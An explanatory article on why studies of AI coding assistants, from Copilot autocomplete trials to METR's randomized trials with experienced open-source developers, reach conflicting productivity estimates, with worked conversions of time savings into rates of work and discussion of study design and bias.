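# Why studies of AI coding assistants disagree about productivity

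## What do these studies measure, and how far apart are their results?

AI coding assistants are tools that write or edit code for a programmer. The simplest, called autocomplete, suggest the next lines as the programmer types. The most capable take a written task, work on it unattended and return a finished code change. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how much these tools affect programmers' productivity, but their results disagree even on whether the effect is positive.

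Two randomized trials show how much the results differ. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that freelance programmers given GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool, finished a set exercise in 55.8% less time than those without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 experienced developers, working on open-source projects they already knew well, took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Estimates from studies other than trials vary even more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated that GitHub developers who adopted every generation of tool made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes) but only 30% more releases (packaged versions that reach users).

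"Productivity" means something different in almost every one of these studies. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes. A typical paper used about five. Even findings about task time are hard to compare, because some researchers used a clock while others asked for percentage estimates or for agreement on a scale. Wittig and colleagues concluded that one can usually compare only the direction of such findings. Some of the differences between results are arithmetic, and a simple conversion removes them. The rest depend on what each study counted and at which stage of software development.

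### How a change reaches users

A change to a program usually begins as an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature, which a team tracks on a platform such as GitHub. A developer works on the issue in a branch, a separate version of the code, so that her changes don't affect colleagues' work. She saves her work in commits, each of which she can later undo, and from time to time builds the program to see whether it compiles. When the work seems complete, she opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the change. They often ask for corrections before they merge it into the main version. The team later packages the accumulated changes as a release, with a version number and a list of what is new.

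The studies measured different points along this path. Peng and colleagues timed participants from when they received a copy of the exercise to their first commit that passed twelve automatic tests, so the result excludes review. Becker and colleagues used the hours developers reported for each task, including corrections made after review. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, counted pull requests per week at three companies. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted a pull request at Microsoft only if colleagues merged it within 28 days. If review and testing take as long as before, a tool that halves the time spent typing code could therefore greatly reduce the time Peng's group measured but barely change the number of releases.

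### Three generations of tool

GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, and it became the first widely used assistant built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code. Copilot read the code and comments around the cursor and suggested a continuation, which the programmer could accept or ignore. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many developers also began pasting questions and code into chatbots. In September 2023, Copilot and the code editor Cursor added chat inside the editor.

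Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The programmer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its own errors while the programmer watches and approves the changes. Cursor and Copilot offer such agents inside the editor. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run from the command line, where the user types commands.

A programmer does not need to watch an autonomous agent work. Since May 2025, developers have been able to assign GitHub issues to Copilot, which makes the change on a remote machine, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request for a person to review. Codex and Claude Code can work interactively or autonomously, so, as Demirer and colleagues point out, whether use is interactive or autonomous depends as much on how closely the developer supervises as on the product.

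The best-known trials mostly tested older tools. Peng's freelancers used Copilot in the weeks before its general launch, and the three-company trial used the autocomplete version of 2022 and 2023. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested three internal Google features in the summer of 2024: code completion, automatic adjustment of pasted code, and edits made from a plain-language request. The developers in the study with the 19% result mainly used Cursor with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models of early 2025, which gave them both chat and an interactive agent.

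### Four kinds of evidence

In a laboratory trial, researchers set everyone the same task, decide at random who may use the tool, and time them. The fixed task is a great strength because a difference in average time can then come only from the tool or from chance. But the task may not resemble ordinary work. Peng's group asked for a toy web server and let participants see the tests they had to pass. Paradis and colleagues started from that exercise and made it more like work at Google by having participants modify ten existing files with 474 lines of code, then update the build and test files. The task still had a known solution, which real work often lacks.

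Field trials also assign access to AI at random, but developers do their normal work. Cui and colleagues analyzed trials at companies that gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot, and compared how many pull requests developers completed with and without access. The period is fixed, but the content of a pull request can vary. Becker and colleagues object that AI may lead developers to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split the same work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without any gain in productivity. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's own conventions keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. That seems a fair defence for autocomplete, where the developer still decides what goes into each pull request, but it is weaker for agents that open pull requests themselves.

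Becker's group avoided the problem by having developers list their tasks first and then randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. The tool could no longer affect what work was timed, but developers still chose which tasks to list. That choice became a serious problem when METR, the research organization behind the trial, ran a follow-up in late 2025. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the tasks or people in a study differ from those left out.

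Activity records, the logs that code-hosting platforms and AI tools keep automatically, cover far more people than any trial and show them doing their normal work. But the tool isn't assigned at random. Developers who adopt early may be more ambitious than others, or may adopt just as a busy project begins, so researchers have to estimate what adopters would have produced without the tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues based this estimate on the output of the adopters' Microsoft coworkers who never used the new agents. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer supposed non-users were using AI privately.

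Self-reports standardize little beyond the wording of the question, and small changes in wording can change the answer a lot. In early 2026 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was a factor of three, while for value it was between 1.4 and 2, depending on how the question was phrased. The two can differ even when people answer honestly. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart of her data in an hour has saved many hours, but on something she might otherwise have skipped. Agreement scales are also ambiguous, as Wittig and colleagues point out, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it did harm. Surveys remain useful because they are cheap and can cover things that logs don't record.

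*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 productivity studies published up to 2025. Nine measured completion time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. Half of the 14 took place in laboratories, and only three inside companies.

### Putting time and output on one scale

A percentage change in time and a percentage change in output are different quantities, even when they describe the same improvement. Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as

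completion-time change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. To find how many tasks a person finishes in a fixed number of hours, relative to working without AI, one inverts the ratio:

relative rate = 1 ÷ (1 + completion-time change)

Peng's freelancers averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a 55.8% reduction in completion time. Someone working at that pace would finish 1 ÷ 0.442, or 2.26, times as many such exercises in a day, which is 126% more. Peng and colleagues call the result a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates the gain by more than half. The 19% slowdown means completing 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, times as many tasks per hour, which is 16% fewer.

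Converting time saved into a rate of work also brings two other results closer together. Paradis and colleagues estimated a 21% reduction in time, which corresponds to working at 1.27 times the rate without AI, though they describe it as a 21% increase in speed. The field trial by Cui and colleagues found a 26% rise in pull requests, which is already a change in rate, to 1.26 times. Paradis and colleagues remark that their result fits with this one, and after the conversion the two almost coincide.

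That agreement is uncertain because both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the Google estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, or from 1.67 down to 0.97 as a rate. The standard error in the field trial implies a range of roughly 1.06 to 1.46. Converting time saved into a rate also assumes that developers spend the saved time on more tasks of the same size, and that the saving applies to all the hours a task requires. If coding takes up half the work behind a pull request and AI cuts only that half by 21%, total time falls by 10.5% and the rate rises to just 1.12.

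Time savings also can't exceed 100%, while a rate of work has no upper limit, so equal increases in time saved correspond to unequal increases in rate. Peng's confidence interval, from 21% to 89% less time, therefore looks much wider as a rate, from 1.27 to about 9 times as fast.

Even the time a task takes is ambiguous when developers use agents. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent, do other work for an hour while it runs, and then spend twenty minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, using the agent either halved the time or increased it by 50%, depending on whether the hour it ran is counted. Some developers in METR's follow-up trial said they had trouble reporting their hours for this reason. Counting tasks finished per week avoids this problem, but researchers must then decide again what counts as one task.

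The table lists eight headline results. The last column shows each one as a multiple of work without the tool, so 1 means no change.

| Study | Tool and period | Participants | Outcome | Published figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022 | 95 freelancers | Time on one set task | 55.8% less | 2.26 |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers at three companies | Pull requests per week | 26% more | 1.26 |
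| Paradis and colleagues | Google's completion and editing features, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Time on one set task | 21% less | 1.27 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, 246 tasks | Time on their own tasks | 19% more | 0.84 |
| METR, follow-up trial | Developers' choice of tools, increasingly agents, late 2025 | 10 returning and 47 new open-source developers | Time on their own tasks | 18% less (returning); 4% less (new) | 1.22; 1.04 |
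| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete plus both kinds of agent, 2022–26 | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Commits; releases | 180% more; 30% more | 2.8; 1.3 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent, early 2026 | Early adopters at Microsoft | Merged pull requests | 24% more | 1.24 |
| METR, survey | Any AI tools, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Self-reported value; speed | 1.4 to 2 times; 3 times | 1.4–2; 3 |

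The results are all expressed as multiples, but their baselines differ. Peng's control group lacked Copilot but could search the web freely, whereas Becker's developers could not use any generative AI on tasks where the trial prohibited it. The Microsoft engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years, including chat and an agent mode, so their 1.24 is on top of any gain from those tools. The 2.8 for commits combines the effects of all three generations.

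The trials also estimate different effects. Becker's figure is the effect of being allowed to use AI, and it includes tasks where the developer chose not to use it. Cui's figure estimates the effect of Copilot on the developers who adopted it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks.

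## What did the trials that found a speedup do?

The best-known evidence that coding assistants save time comes from trials run between 2022 and 2024. Participants mostly had autocomplete, sometimes with chat or simple editing features, and no trial tested an agent. The results therefore apply to tools that developers have largely moved on from.

### Timing a set task

Peng and colleagues recruited their 95 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, in May and June 2022. Most came from India and Pakistan, and they had six years of coding experience on average. Each had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that would read a text request for a file and return either the file or the right error code. The Copilot group first watched a one-minute video about the tool. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. A Copilot user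 who took that group's average time of 71 minutes would have earned $80, and a member of the control group who took its average of 161 minutes would have earned $20.

The 55.8% saving had a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0017). The gap also remained when the researchers dropped the four slowest people, all of them in the control group. But the times cover only the 70 participants who completed both the task and the survey (35 of the 45 assigned Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it). The true saving was larger than 55.8% if the control group lost more of its slow programmers, and smaller if some people gave up because Copilot led them into dead ends.

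Becker and colleagues object that the exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the material that language models learn from. Copilot was trained on public code from GitHub, where simple web servers are common. A tool trained on many versions of the answer can supply long correct passages, but is less likely to do so for a company's private code. This limits how far the figure applies to other work, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong, because programmers do write routine code and the job advertisement described the exercise as routine.

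The visible tests also limit this trial. Both groups had them, so the comparison was fair, but participants always knew when they could stop. In ordinary work, someone has to decide whether generated code is right, and this trial left out most of that effort.

The task at Google was harder to solve from public examples. Paradis and colleagues asked 96 full-time engineers to build a service that logs messages from a fictional product to Google's internal storage. The task required knowledge of Google's infrastructure, and participants had not worked on that code before. Everyone received the same training on the AI features, and then half were randomly assigned to switch them on and the other half to switch them off. The researchers used activity logs to measure how long the task took.

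The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the control group 114, a saving of 16%. The published figure of 21% comes from a regression that adjusts for seniority and coding habits and uses the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of very slow participants. The adjustment mattered because, by chance, 44% of the AI group said they coded for five or more hours a day, against 28% of the control group. These heavy coders took about 32% less time than other participants with the same seniority and access to AI. A regression that adjusted only for knowledge of the task's language and subject put the saving at 26%.

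The 21% estimate has an interval from 40% less time to 3% more, and it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). An unadjusted comparison met that threshold (p = 0.038). The trial therefore suggests a moderate time saving but doesn't rule out that there was none.

The drop from 56% to 21% could be due to the more realistic task, the different tools or the different people. Paradis and colleagues think the people are a likelier explanation than the task. Chance could also explain it. Judging by the two published intervals, the 35-point gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, slightly less than researchers usually require before they call a difference real.

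Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, fixed the time instead and counted how many requirements from a prepared list people implemented. Their 24 participants, nine of them professional software developers, had about 15 minutes for each of three small Python tasks. They did one with Copilot, one with a GPT-3 chatbot and one with only a web browser, in an order that varied from person to person. With either AI tool, they implemented about 65% more requirements than with the browser alone, and code quality did not differ significantly. The paper reports a test across all three conditions (p = 0.037) but no confidence interval.

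Weber and colleagues found a smaller speedup than Peng's trial, although they say that their result matches its 56%. Their figure is an increase in the rate of work, while Peng's is a reduction in time. Expressed as rates, people with AI worked 1.65 times as fast as those without it in Weber's trial and 2.26 times as fast in Peng's. Weber's trial also had so few participants that one person's unusual behavior could noticeably change the result. One participant copied the task description into the editor, let Copilot write most of the code and finished in just under four minutes, apparently without checking the code thoroughly.

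Such shortcuts do not always save time. Weber and colleagues describe an earlier Copilot study by Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman that found no significant difference in completion time. Some participants accepted faulty suggestions and then lost the time they had saved to debugging.

### Three field trials

A laboratory trial cannot show whether developers use the time they save to finish more work. To look for this, Cui and colleagues counted weekly pull requests at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The table gives the latest published estimates of the effect on developers who used the tool. The intervals and weights follow from the published standard errors.

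| Company | Trial period | Developers analyzed | How access worked | Change in pull requests | 95% interval | Weight in pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,521 | Random individuals and teams, invited by email | +27.4% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | July–Dec 2023 | 316 | Random individuals, with training and encouragement from managers | +17.9% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
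| Unnamed manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,030 | All teams, invited in random order over about six weeks | +54.0% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Pooled | | 4,867 | | +26.1% | +6% to +46% | 100% |

The intervals are wide because pull requests are rare and uneven. Before the trials, control-group developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, where a change usually affects a client's live system and has to pass several reviews. Most developers completed none in most weeks, but the most any Microsoft developer completed in one week was 892. At Accenture's rate, an 18% increase means one extra pull request per developer about every 43 weeks, which is too small a change to detect with a few hundred people.

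Cui and colleagues therefore combined the three estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled estimate = sum of (estimate ÷ standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ standard error²)

Combining the three companies' results reduced the standard error from 12.9 percentage points at Microsoft alone to 10.3. The manufacturer employed 62% of the developers but contributes only 6% of the weight, because its last teams gained access just weeks after the first. The result is therefore less precise than one would expect from a total of 4,867 developers. Chance could easily account for the differences among the companies, but if the true effects do differ, the 26% average may not be accurate for any of them.

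### Being offered Copilot and using it

Many developers who could use Copilot did not. At Microsoft, the share who had signed up reached 42.5% only after two reminders in February 2023. At Accenture, it levelled off at just over 60%. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because developers who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't. Researchers can instead compare everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't, because those groups were assigned at random. But this measures the effect of the offer, which understates the effect of using Copilot because some people who were offered it never used it.

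The correction is a division:

effect of use = effect of offer ÷ (share using the tool in the offered group − share using it in the control group)

During the first 21 weeks at Accenture, developers offered Copilot completed 9.4% more pull requests than the control group. The average gap in use between the two groups was about 50 percentage points, and dividing by that gap gives an estimated effect of 18.7% from using Copilot. At Microsoft, the offer raised output by 3.9% over the first 29 weeks. Few people signed up before the reminders, so the average gap in use was only about 18 percentage points, and the same division gives an estimated effect of 22.2%.

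Dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty along with the estimate. Across the two companies in those weeks, offering Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7%, with an interval from 2% fewer to 12% more. The estimated effect of using Copilot is a 20.2% increase, with an interval from 8% fewer to 48% more. A manager deciding whether to buy licences in 2023 might reasonably have cared more about the 4.7% figure, since it describes what happened when a company made Copilot available and let staff decide whether to use it.

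The correction also assumes that the offer affected output only through use of the tool. That is easy to believe when the offer was an email, but less certain at Accenture, where training and attention from managers might have changed how people worked in other ways. The result applies only to developers whom the offer persuaded to use the tool. Cui and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's staff may have signed up because they expected to benefit, while some at Accenture may have done so to satisfy their managers.

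The researchers reached the headline 26.1% by adding data from after the control groups gained access and giving most weight to the weeks when the gap in use between the groups was widest. At Microsoft, those were the weeks around March 2023. The weighting makes statistical sense because weeks in which both groups use Copilot about equally carry little information about its effect. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate falls to 18.7%, with an interval from 11% fewer to 48% more. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an earlier preview, gave gains of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, depending on the method.

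The researchers did not preregister an analysis plan, so readers cannot check which method they would have chosen before seeing the data. They did publish the unweighted figures and disclose an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned in April 2023 after layoffs that removed 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimate was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Adding this trial lowers the pooled gain to 21.3%, which is still statistically significant.

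The same data also show what random assignment contributes. Cui and colleagues ran a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. It estimated a gain of 7.6% at Microsoft, compared with 27.4% from random assignment, and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 17.9%. The confidence intervals around the randomized estimates are wide enough to include both difference-in-differences figures. Still, the difference-in-differences estimate was lower at Microsoft and higher at Accenture, so no single correction for who chooses to adopt would have fixed both.

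### Newer and more junior developers

Cui and colleagues state in their abstract that less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it. The evidence on adoption is good. By the end of the data, 82% of Microsoft developers with below-median tenure had tried the tool, against 72% of those who had been there longer. (The median was somewhere between two and four years.)

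The evidence on gains is weaker. Among users, newer staff completed 39% more pull requests and longer-serving staff 13% more. Junior staff completed 40% more and senior staff 7% more. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.21 for tenure and 0.13 for rank). Commits and builds show the same pattern, but they come from the same people and so add little independent support. The gains also don't fall steadily as developers' earlier output rises. They were 15%, 53%, 31% and 18% from the least to the most productive quarter of developers.

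The effect of being offered Copilot differed more clearly by length of service. Cui and colleagues found that newer staff who were offered it completed 15% more pull requests, while longer-serving staff completed 5% fewer, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They point out that this comparison combines how many people took up Copilot with how much it helped them. But low take-up can only pull an effect towards zero, so it could not turn a gain into a loss. If the 5% fall is real, either Copilot hindered some longer-serving developers or their output was declining for another reason.

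The laboratory trials do not settle whether less experienced developers benefit more. Peng's freelancers seemed to benefit more if they had fewer years of experience, but that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.063) in an analysis that tested eight characteristics. At Google, the estimated speedup was larger for senior engineers, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.71).

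### Fixed and open-ended outcomes

Everyone in Peng's trial built the same web server, whereas a weekly count of pull requests is open-ended. Becker and colleagues warned that such a count can rise just because developers divide the same work into smaller pieces. The number of commits provides a rough check, because it should have risen about as fast as the number of pull requests if those had kept their usual size. Commits rose by 13.6% and pull requests by 26.1%, so the average pull request contained about 10% fewer commits.

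Smaller pull requests would produce that pattern, but so would developers writing more code between commits. The difference may also be noise, since both estimates have standard errors of about 10 points. At Microsoft, the share of a pull request's reviewers who approved it rose by about 10% in relative terms. Cui and colleagues take this as a positive sign for quality, but reviewers may also find small changes easier to approve. Splitting work into smaller pull requests could therefore account for part of the 26%, but these data can't show how much.

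Fixed outcomes do not capture the extra jobs that developers take on because AI has made them easier, or the saved hours that developers spend in meetings. Cui and colleagues give the second as one reason their gain is smaller than Peng's, since coding is only part of a developer's job. Maier and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found the same gap between laboratory and company results.

Weber's method combines some of the advantages, because participants worked under time pressure on requirements that the researchers had already divided up. Becker's group also set its tasks in advance, but it used real work and found a slowdown.

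### Who ran the trials

Employees of companies that make these tools wrote or co-wrote all of these studies except Weber's, which came from LMU Munich. Peng works at Microsoft Research, and two of the three co-authors worked at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The third, Demirer, is at MIT. The Google trial's authors all worked for Google and acknowledge the risk in evaluating their own team's tools, which outsiders could not use. Cui and colleagues, who wrote the field study, are two Microsoft researchers and four academics at Princeton, MIT and the Wharton School. MIT's generative AI initiative funded two of the academics. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analyzed the data.

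None of this invalidates the results. Random assignment keeps a comparison fair regardless of who funds it, and the field study passed peer review and came with public data files. A company's interests are more likely to affect which task it sets, which outcomes it reports and how it describes them. Research on earlier programming practices gives some reason to be concerned about this.

The way the Accenture results are described can change what they seem to show. In *Research* (2024), a blog post about a randomized trial at Accenture, GitHub reported 8.7% more pull requests and 84% more successful builds, and presented the builds as evidence of better code. GitHub does not specify which of Accenture's two trials the post covers. In the trial that ran to completion, Cui and colleagues found that Copilot users built their code 92% more often, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by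 17%. Together those changes would give roughly 60% more successful builds, even though a larger share of attempts failed.

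## Why did METR's trial find a slowdown, and does it still hold?

METR is a non-profit institute that studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose. It doesn't sell a coding assistant, though the software developer Simon Willison notes that it has contributed to the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their models. METR studied programmers partly because it wanted to know when AI might start to speed up AI research itself, as it told developers in its recruitment notice.

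In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, developers did real work from a task list fixed in advance. They also knew their code far better than the participants in the laboratory trials knew theirs.

### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. They selected about 20 of the 51 developers who responded, and 16 supplied the data for the analysis. They dropped three others, two because their projects had paused and one for often using AI on tasks where the rules prohibited it. On average, the 16 had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

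Each developer first listed work she already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, she forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR asked developers to break long jobs into tasks of two hours or less. After these steps, the researchers assigned each task by a simulated coin flip, which allowed AI on 136 tasks and prohibited it on 110.

Developers could use any tool when AI was allowed, or none if they thought it wouldn't help, and they could still use a search engine when AI wasn't allowed. METR paid them $150 an hour, gave them Cursor subscriptions and held a half-hour call to train them to use Cursor's agent. They usually recorded their screens. They submitted the finished code through their project's normal review, then reported how many minutes of active work they had done before and after review.

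### From a 34% gap to a 19% slowdown

Tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed. But random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still distorts the comparison. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for the difference reduces the slowdown to about 22% (1.34 divided by 116/106 is about 1.22).

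Becker and colleagues made this adjustment with a log-linear regression:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the rules allowed it and 0 if they didn't. The constant α sets the baseline, and δ describes how actual time rises with the forecast. The researchers wanted β, the difference in log time between AI and no-AI tasks with the same forecast. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β stands for the same percentage change whether a task takes twenty minutes or four hours. One converts it back with

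completion-time change = e^β − 1

A β of about 0.174 gives the published slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The logarithm also limits the influence of a few very long tasks, which may explain the rest of the drop from 22% to 19%. Controlling for the forecast doesn't bias the result, because developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI. Three other versions of the regression each produced a slowdown of similar size.

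### What developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, their estimate implies 48 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies 71.

Outside experts made larger errors. Becker's group described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and paid them according to how accurate their predictions were. The economists predicted that AI would reduce the time developers took by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

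The developers wrongly expected AI to save time on nearly every task, but they were otherwise reasonable judges of their work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They could also tell which tasks suited AI better. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank.

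Developers can easily misjudge whether AI sped them up, because they do each task only once, with AI or without it, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. A 19% slowdown adds about 11 minutes to an hour's work, which is hard to notice when tasks vary from minutes to hours. The workers in METR's 2026 survey, who reported a threefold gain in speed, had the same difficulty.

### Where the time went

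To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. They discarded recordings that were faulty, showed rule-breaking or disagreed with the reported time by more than 20%, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also wrote prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

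If the recorded tasks are typical, reviewing and waiting cannot account for the whole slowdown. When a task takes 19% longer, the extra time is 16% of the total, but reviewing and waiting took up only 13%. Developers presumably also saved some time on typing, which leaves even more extra time to explain, so prompting and idleness must have contributed. However, the recorded tasks may not be typical, because the labelers started with the shortest recordings. Some of the idle time may also have been waiting, since one developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked.

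### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and they were unsure about the other ten.

The first of the five is the developers' optimism. They could have avoided a slowdown by ignoring AI whenever it wasted their time, but people who believe a tool is helping will keep using it. This explains why the slowdown lasted, though not how AI slowed them down in the first place.

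Unreliable output is a more direct cause of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and they often spent time checking or repairing code before rejecting it. One developer lost at least an hour this way, then reverted all the changes and did the task by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

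The developers' knowledge of their projects also seems to have contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed them more on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks they could do from memory. By contrast, one developer using an unfamiliar feature of Git, the version-control system, estimated that AI saved him three hours. The researchers collected the task ratings only for the second half of the tasks and call the evidence moderate.

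The remaining two factors are the size of the projects and their maintainers' unwritten knowledge. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it, but the AI lacks this information. Both explanations are plausible, though the evidence for them is mainly developers' comments. The trial did not compare large projects with small ones.

The table gives the evidence on nine of the other factors.

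| Possible explanation | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers did more within each task when they had AI | Unclear | 47% more lines of code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but developers who reported doing extra work slowed down less |
| Developers accepted slower work because it was easier | Unclear | 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial; reports on effort were mixed |
| AI-assisted code needed more repair after review | Unclear | 15 minutes of work after review with AI, 9 without; not a significant difference |
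| AI responded too slowly | Unclear | Waiting took 4% of the time |
| Developers got less from the models than they could have | Unclear | The trial did not test costlier methods, such as generating many solutions and picking the best |
| Developers were not used to Cursor as an editor | Unlikely | 24% slowdown among those who used similar editors with and without AI |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | Unlikely | AI use in 3 of 54 recordings where it was prohibited; no AI use in 16% of those where it was allowed |
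| Developers left some assigned tasks unfinished | Unlikely | 21% slowdown among developers who left none unfinished |
| The models were out of date | Unlikely | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best available at the time |

These conclusions are tentative, as Becker and colleagues stress, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. If the tasks are split in half, the difference between the two halves' results has about twice the standard error of the overall estimate, so it must be about as large as the width of the overall confidence interval to be statistically significant. For example, one half would have to show a slowdown of about 2% and the other 39%. The trial would usually miss a factor with a moderate influence, and with so many comparisons, a few patterns will appear by chance.

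### Objections to the result

The trial had only 16 developers, but it randomized tasks rather than people, so the estimate of the average effect depends on 246 random assignments. Three-quarters of the developers slowed down, so the result did not come from one or two of them. Still, tasks done by the same person are not fully independent. Standard errors that allow for this gave similar intervals, while a method that also resampled the developers gave somewhat wider ones. Since the published interval starts at a slowdown of just 2%, a wider one could well include zero. The small number of developers also limits how far the result applies to anyone else, whichever statistical method is used.

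The trial found little evidence that developers slowed down because they were new to Cursor, another objection critics can raise. Only 44% had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference. However, the one developer who reported more than 50 hours with Cursor finished about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After the paper appeared, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduced the heavy users' average gain to roughly zero. With only two such developers, the trial can't show whether long practice helps.

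The developers reported their own times, and these reports closely matched the recordings where those existed. For the same tasks, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the self-reports 24%. The developers did misjudge how AI affected their speed, but reporting the minutes one has just worked is easier than estimating how long the task would have taken without AI. Any bias from their optimism about AI should also have made AI look faster.

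The experiment may have encouraged developers to use AI too much, as several said it had. Those who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who had used it normally, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. Hourly pay gave developers no reason to rush, although this was true whether or not a task allowed AI. Becker and colleagues considered bonuses for finished tasks but worried that developers would then split up their work or lower their standards.

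The researchers largely accept that the setting was unusual. They do not claim their developers represent most programmers, and they say the results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also warn that the finding might soon be outdated. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but left out documentation or tests and broke style rules.

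METR's trial gives fairly good evidence that early-2025 AI tools did not save the participating developers the time they thought they had saved. The evidence that the tools slowed them down is weaker, and the size of any slowdown is very uncertain.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that they were unreliable. Ten returning developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. They could use the latest tools, and many had begun working with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Developers again listed their tasks before the random assignment, but METR paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

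| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Many people quoted the middle row as a finding that AI now makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this. The figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes a modest slowdown.

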